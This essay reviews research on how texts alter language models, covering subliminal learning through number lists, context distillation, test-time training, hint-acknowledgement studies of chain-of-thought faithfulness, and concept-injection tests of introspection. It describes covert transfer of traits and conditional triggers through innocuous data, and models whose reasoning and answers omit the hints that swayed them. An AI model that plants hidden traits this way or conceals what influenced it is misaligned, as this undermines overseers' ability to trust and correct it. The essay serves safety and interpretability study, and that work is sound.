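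Nief and colleagues showed that the effect of training can be limited to a narrow context. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a standard system prompt that began "You are Qwen". With that prompt in place, wolves came up in 50% of the model's answers, compared with 9% before training. When they removed the prompt, the figure was only 13%, even though the altered weights were still in place.

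*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how numbers can convey a fondness for cats. The paper found that the teacher's instruction acts much like adding one fixed vector to its activations. Strengthening this vector makes the model much more likely to name cats and, by an accident of this particular model's training, slightly more likely to write certain numbers. The student is trained to write those numbers. Strengthening the same vector is a simple way to do so, and the student then names cats as well.

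Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its lists, and almost none of the preference reached the student. They also reversed the corresponding shift in a trained student, which removed more than half of its new behaviour.

This also explains why the teacher and student normally have to start from the same model. A different model has its own version of the dial, with different side effects on numbers. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues got only weak transfer between different models. Such transfer is stronger when the teacher answers ordinary questions instead, even though the researchers filter out mentions of the preference. Several groups attribute this to faint traces of the preference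 left in the wording.

The order of the numbers may not matter much either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the lists with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to write first. In small models, the new lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect.

Skills and other behaviors can transfer as well as preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and fine-tuned a student on its answers to unrelated requests, after removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to as much as 60%. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests didn't improve. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained on number lists, learning from the teacher's probabilities for each token as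 well as the numbers themselves. The student then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names.

These results are the clearest case of a text changing a model without the model understanding anything in it, because the lists contain no statement about cats. A person would not learn from them that cats are lovable, however long they studied them. The student did, in a sense, decode information about the teacher, but only because it happened to be built on the same underlying model.

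It is less clear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests can't distinguish a preference for cats from a tendency to mention them, because the teachers always favoured the animal being tested. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no preference can also shift the probability of a trait, so comparisons with neutral data are essential.

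### Turning a page into weights

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to predict a page. Context distillation trains it to behave as if the page were in its context. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the page $c$ and answers questions about it. Another copy, the student, gets each question $x$ without the page and learns to give the same answers $y$. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the goal as

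$$\min_{\theta_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_c$ for the student's, and KL is the same measure of difference between probabilities that the persuasion score uses. If the training succeeds, the difference is close to zero and the student no longer needs the page. The implicit weight update that Dherin and colleagues derived also stands in for a page, but it differs for every token, whereas this method looks for one set of weights that suits many questions.

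Context distillation dates from 2021. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), early versions built fixed instructions or a persona into a model. In a newer variant, described in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes its own answers without the text in its context and is then trained towards what the teacher would have written.

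Context distillation is slow because each page needs its own round of training. Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network to skip that round. It takes the activations a page produces in the model and outputs an adapter in less than a second, compared with 40 seconds or more for ordinary distillation. On a standard reading test, the model with the adapter and no text reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context.

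They also fed the second network activations from a model that can process images. With the resulting adapter, a text-only model, which can't process images, could identify which of ten kinds of object a picture showed with 75% accuracy. The adapter gave the model information that it had not got by reading.

An adapter is a removable change to a model's weights. If a user loads one for a contract in the morning and deletes it at noon, the model is exactly as it was before. It would be odd to count this as a real change but not count the effect of a saved note that influences the model's answers for a year.

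Test-time training updates a model's weights while it processes a text. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built models whose attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, approximately. After every 1,000 tokens, a training step on those tokens changes some of the weights in the last quarter of the model's layers. The researchers had trained the starting weights so that these steps would help. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, their largest model predicted the next token slightly better than one with attention to the whole text.

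The model that trained as it read was much worse than the model with full attention at finding a particular detail. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, it retrieved the passkey 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the model with full attention. A model with the same short attention window but no training steps scored 7%. So the training steps helped the model predict the rest of the book but didn't help it recall the passkey.

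Tandon and colleagues compare this with human memory. People may forget the first word of a lecture they heard years ago but keep the intuition they got from it. They suggest that the recent tokens in their model resemble short-term memory and the updated weights resemble long-term memory. The comparison fits what the model loses and keeps, but "long-term" overstates how long the updates last, since in these experiments they lasted for one text. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the older term "fast weights" for weights that a model updates as it processes a prompt.

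### Whether a contrast remains

These methods make reading and learning harder to tell apart. *RoDeL* (2026) describes context distillation as "writing" a document into an adapter and then "reading" the adapter to answer questions. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) still draws a practical distinction, since someone has to supply a text in a prompt again for every new question. Software does this automatically with a saved note, so the user may not notice even that difference.

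When a page is in the prompt, the model has it word for word and can check it, quote it or set it aside. Ordinary training uses the page only to correct the model's predictions, and those corrections depend on the page's wording and order. Context distillation falls in between, because the student model learns from what the teacher model did with the page in its prompt.

This could affect whether the model accepts what a text claims. Training on the baking page rewards the model for writing "450". Context distillation rewards it for what it would have written with the page in front of it. If the teacher would have answered that the page recommends 450°F but most cakes bake at 350°F, a good student should learn to answer the same way. The page would then have changed the weights permanently without the model accepting its claim. The reading tests that Charakorn and colleagues used can't show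 whether this happens, because they only measure whether a model can find what a passage contains. To find out, researchers would have to distil a page that the teacher rejects and then ask the student for a recipe.

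## What models say about how a text affected them

If researchers could find out how a text had affected a model by asking the model, they could skip many of these experiments. Suppose a user gives a model a long essay against eating meat and asks what effect the essay had. The model might answer that the essay moved it and will stay with it, or that it merely processed the tokens. It could have learned to write either answer without checking anything about itself.

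People have written many reviews and letters about books that moved them, and a model trained on such text can produce a similar response to any essay. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that examples of introspection in the training data give models a "playbook" for acting introspective, whether or not they are. There are also precedents for a more detached response, such as articles explaining that chatbots only predict the next token. Developers may also reward one of these kinds of response when they train a model to behave as an assistant.

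If a model says "I merely processed the tokens" about a text, the statement is true of every text it receives, so it doesn't show how that particular text affected it. A model can also correctly call itself a transformer without examining its own architecture, because training taught it to. Lindsey therefore requires an introspective report to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that says an essay will stay with it is usually wrong, because an ordinary conversation causes no lasting change in the model.

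A model's report that a text affected it is stronger evidence the more likely the model is to say so when it's true than when it's false. Suppose a model claims to be moved by 90% of the essays that change its later answers and by 85% of those that don't. If we thought there was a 50% chance that an essay had changed the model's answers, the model's claim to be moved by it should raise that to only about 51%. To find the real percentages, we need to measure changes in the model's answers without relying on its reports.

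### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can test whether a model reports a text's influence on it by planting a hint in a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that suggestions from a supposed expert, or patterns in the position of the right answers, influenced models whose explanations never mentioned them.

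In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two models that reason at length before answering. The hints included an expert's supposed opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, and an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

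Young repeated the design with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge had a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate also depends heavily on how acknowledgements are counted. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was 68.3% when a Claude model judged the reasoning and 98.9% with a method that began by searching for words such as "professor".

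Models acknowledged the supposedly stolen answers 79.4% of the time, but they acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, models will rarely acknowledge the texts that help them.

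The final answers mentioned the hints much less often than the reasoning did. A keyword search found a mention in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That seems too strong, because the prompt told them to select one answer, and leaving out how they chose it needn't be suppression. Still, anyone who sees only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgements. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% of 10,506 influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning alone, and 0.5% mentioned it in the answer alone.

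A model may leave a hint out of its reasoning without concealing it. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, and tests this by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points. If so, there may be no step at which the model decided to follow the hint, and so no decision for it to report.

Where a text appears also affects how often models acknowledge its influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's leanings along with a question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information came in identical words, either in the user's message or from a software tool. When their answers matched the user's leanings, all the models were less likely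 to state in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer if the information had come from the tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also stated this less often when they had to infer the leanings from raw emails or notes than when they had a summary.

However, some of these matches may be coincidences. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the user's leanings only 43 to 58% of the time, about as often as if the models had picked a side at random. Gema and colleagues left out questions on which a model already took a firm position without the information, but answers to the remaining questions could still match by chance, and in those cases the model had no influence to report.

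### Asking what would have changed the answer

In these studies, nobody asked the models whether the hint had mattered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models this kind of question in *Would this change your answer?* and checked the replies by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain some code and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The names had misled the model, so if someone asks it whether renaming the inputs would change its description, the correct answer is yes.

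Karvonen and colleagues generated thousands of investigations like this and trained models to answer such questions about their own responses. The trained models improved substantially on new cases, including ones with planted hints. This makes their reports more useful, but it doesn't show introspection, since a programmer who saw the misleading names could make the same prediction. The researchers don't claim to have shown introspection. They also gave the task to a separate model that saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. Giving it tools that read the first model's activations, including a natural language autoencoder, didn't improve its predictions.

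### Thoughts that aren't in the text

To rule out inference from the text, researchers have to change something that the text doesn't reveal. In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey did this by adding vectors that represent concepts to a model's activations. The vector for "bread", for example, is the activations for "Tell me about bread" minus the average for other words. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" in this way, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about.

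With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the detection before writing the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own output. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and injecting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions. A correct report is therefore good evidence of an injection in this set-up, but a failure to report one is only weak evidence that there was none. If half the trials contain an injection, a failure lowers the chance of one from 50% to about 44%.

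A second experiment tested whether models could tell an injected concept from the text they were processing. For each of 50 pairs of words and sentences, Lindsey injected the word's vector at the tokens of the unrelated sentence, then asked the model either what word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. The sentence had to be repeated exactly. A judge matched the model's word to a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. All the models did well above chance at getting both right, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injection evidently hadn't overwritten the sentence or led the models to treat the extra word as part of it.

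This is weaker evidence of introspection than the first experiment. The question assumes that the model has a word in mind, so there are no false alarms to count, and a vector that makes "bread" more likely could produce the right answer without the model noticing anything. Removing the instruction "Answer immediately" also made the Opus models much worse at the task.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" before that reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply had no such effect, so the model's report depended on its earlier activations.

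### What the models detect

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models to study what a model detects when it reports an injection. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual but lack reliable access to what it is. But injections also led to some plainly false reports. With one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

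In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to their activations. A report of an injection may therefore mean only that the model detected something odd.

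These results don't contradict Lindsey's experiment with sentences, even apart from the difference in models. Lindsey's models had to retrieve a word and a sentence, while Singh's had to identify where an influence came from. Identifying the source matters more for claims about the effect of a text, because a model that says "the essay changed my mind" is making a claim about a source.

Reports also depend on how the prompt describes the situation. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed the injection before asking about it. Without further information, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. The middle layers carried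 a strong signal for "yes" that the last few layers weakened, so the model's denials did not reliably reflect what its activations contained. The same kind of document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Training also affects these reports. Base models, which haven't had post-training, did no better in Lindsey's first experiment than their false alarms would predict. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection was strongest when a model was acting as the trained assistant. So training can help a model give accurate reports, as well as teach it stock answers.

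*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes injecting the vectors that the Jacobian lens assigns to particular words. Injecting the vector for "lightning" into the user's message led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name lightning as the injected thought, and the method worked in most trials. But the researchers had already written the start of the model's reply, which claimed to have detected something, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the model would report an injection when there was none. Without an injection, the most likely answer was "elephant".

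The experiment is more informative about which activations a model can report. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part within the J-space, which the lens can translate into words, and the rest. The J-space part made up only 6 or 7% of the vector's variance, but injecting it produced correct reports almost as often as injecting the lens vectors. Injecting the rest produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. A text could therefore affect a model's processing in many ways that the model can't report, and a sincere report of no effect would not rule them out.

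### An objection the model doesn't voice

In one experiment from the same study, a model's activations did not match its words. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When it had a clear preference, they wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the other option. Immediately after that choice, the word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when they made the model choose the option it preferred, and in the base model.

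The model's replies showed no such objection. It argued for the imposed choice in 88% of cases and ended its reply in 11%. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. When the researchers instead made it state a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or attribute an obviously wrong preference to someone else, it argued for the error only 3% of the time and nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

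The model may have had no error to correct. A debater assigned to defend cheap food can argue well without changing her mind. Nobody asked Sonnet whether it agreed with what it was writing, and in Lindsey's experiment, models usually disowned an imposed word when asked directly. The researchers also only read "BUT" from the activations and didn't remove it, so we don't know how it affects the model's behaviour. The result still shows that a model's fluent argument for a position is poor evidence that it prefers that position, which matters for the studies that measured persuasion by what models said after a debate or a book.

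### When a report adds evidence

A model's report adds evidence if it tracks an influence that nobody could have inferred from the text alone. Even a task that seems to require introspection can be solved without it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and used the models' activations to measure how strongly they held the false belief and the true one. After seeing some examples, the models had to sort cases by these measurements, and their success looked like knowledge of their own beliefs. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on only two names from each case, such as "France" and "Rome". For Llama 3 70B, the classifiers were right 50% of the time on the true belief and 55% on the false one, compared with 46% and 54% for the model. The model could have got its results from something as simple as how common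 the names are.

A fairer test could use the baking page. Researchers would run a model twice with the same page and request for a recipe. In one run, they would block attention from later tokens to the page's temperature claim, without telling the model. In each run, before the model wrote the recipe, they would ask whether the page would affect the temperature it chose, then compare its answer with the recipe it wrote. A second model would make the same prediction from the text alone. Since the text is identical in both runs, the second model could only guess which run was which.

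A third run would block attention to an irrelevant sentence instead, to check whether the model was only detecting that something was wrong. If the model predicted that the page would affect its recipe in the first and third runs but not in the second, and the recipes matched those predictions, its reports would give us information that we could not get from the text. If it gave the same answer in all three runs, we would learn more from reading the recipes than from its reports.
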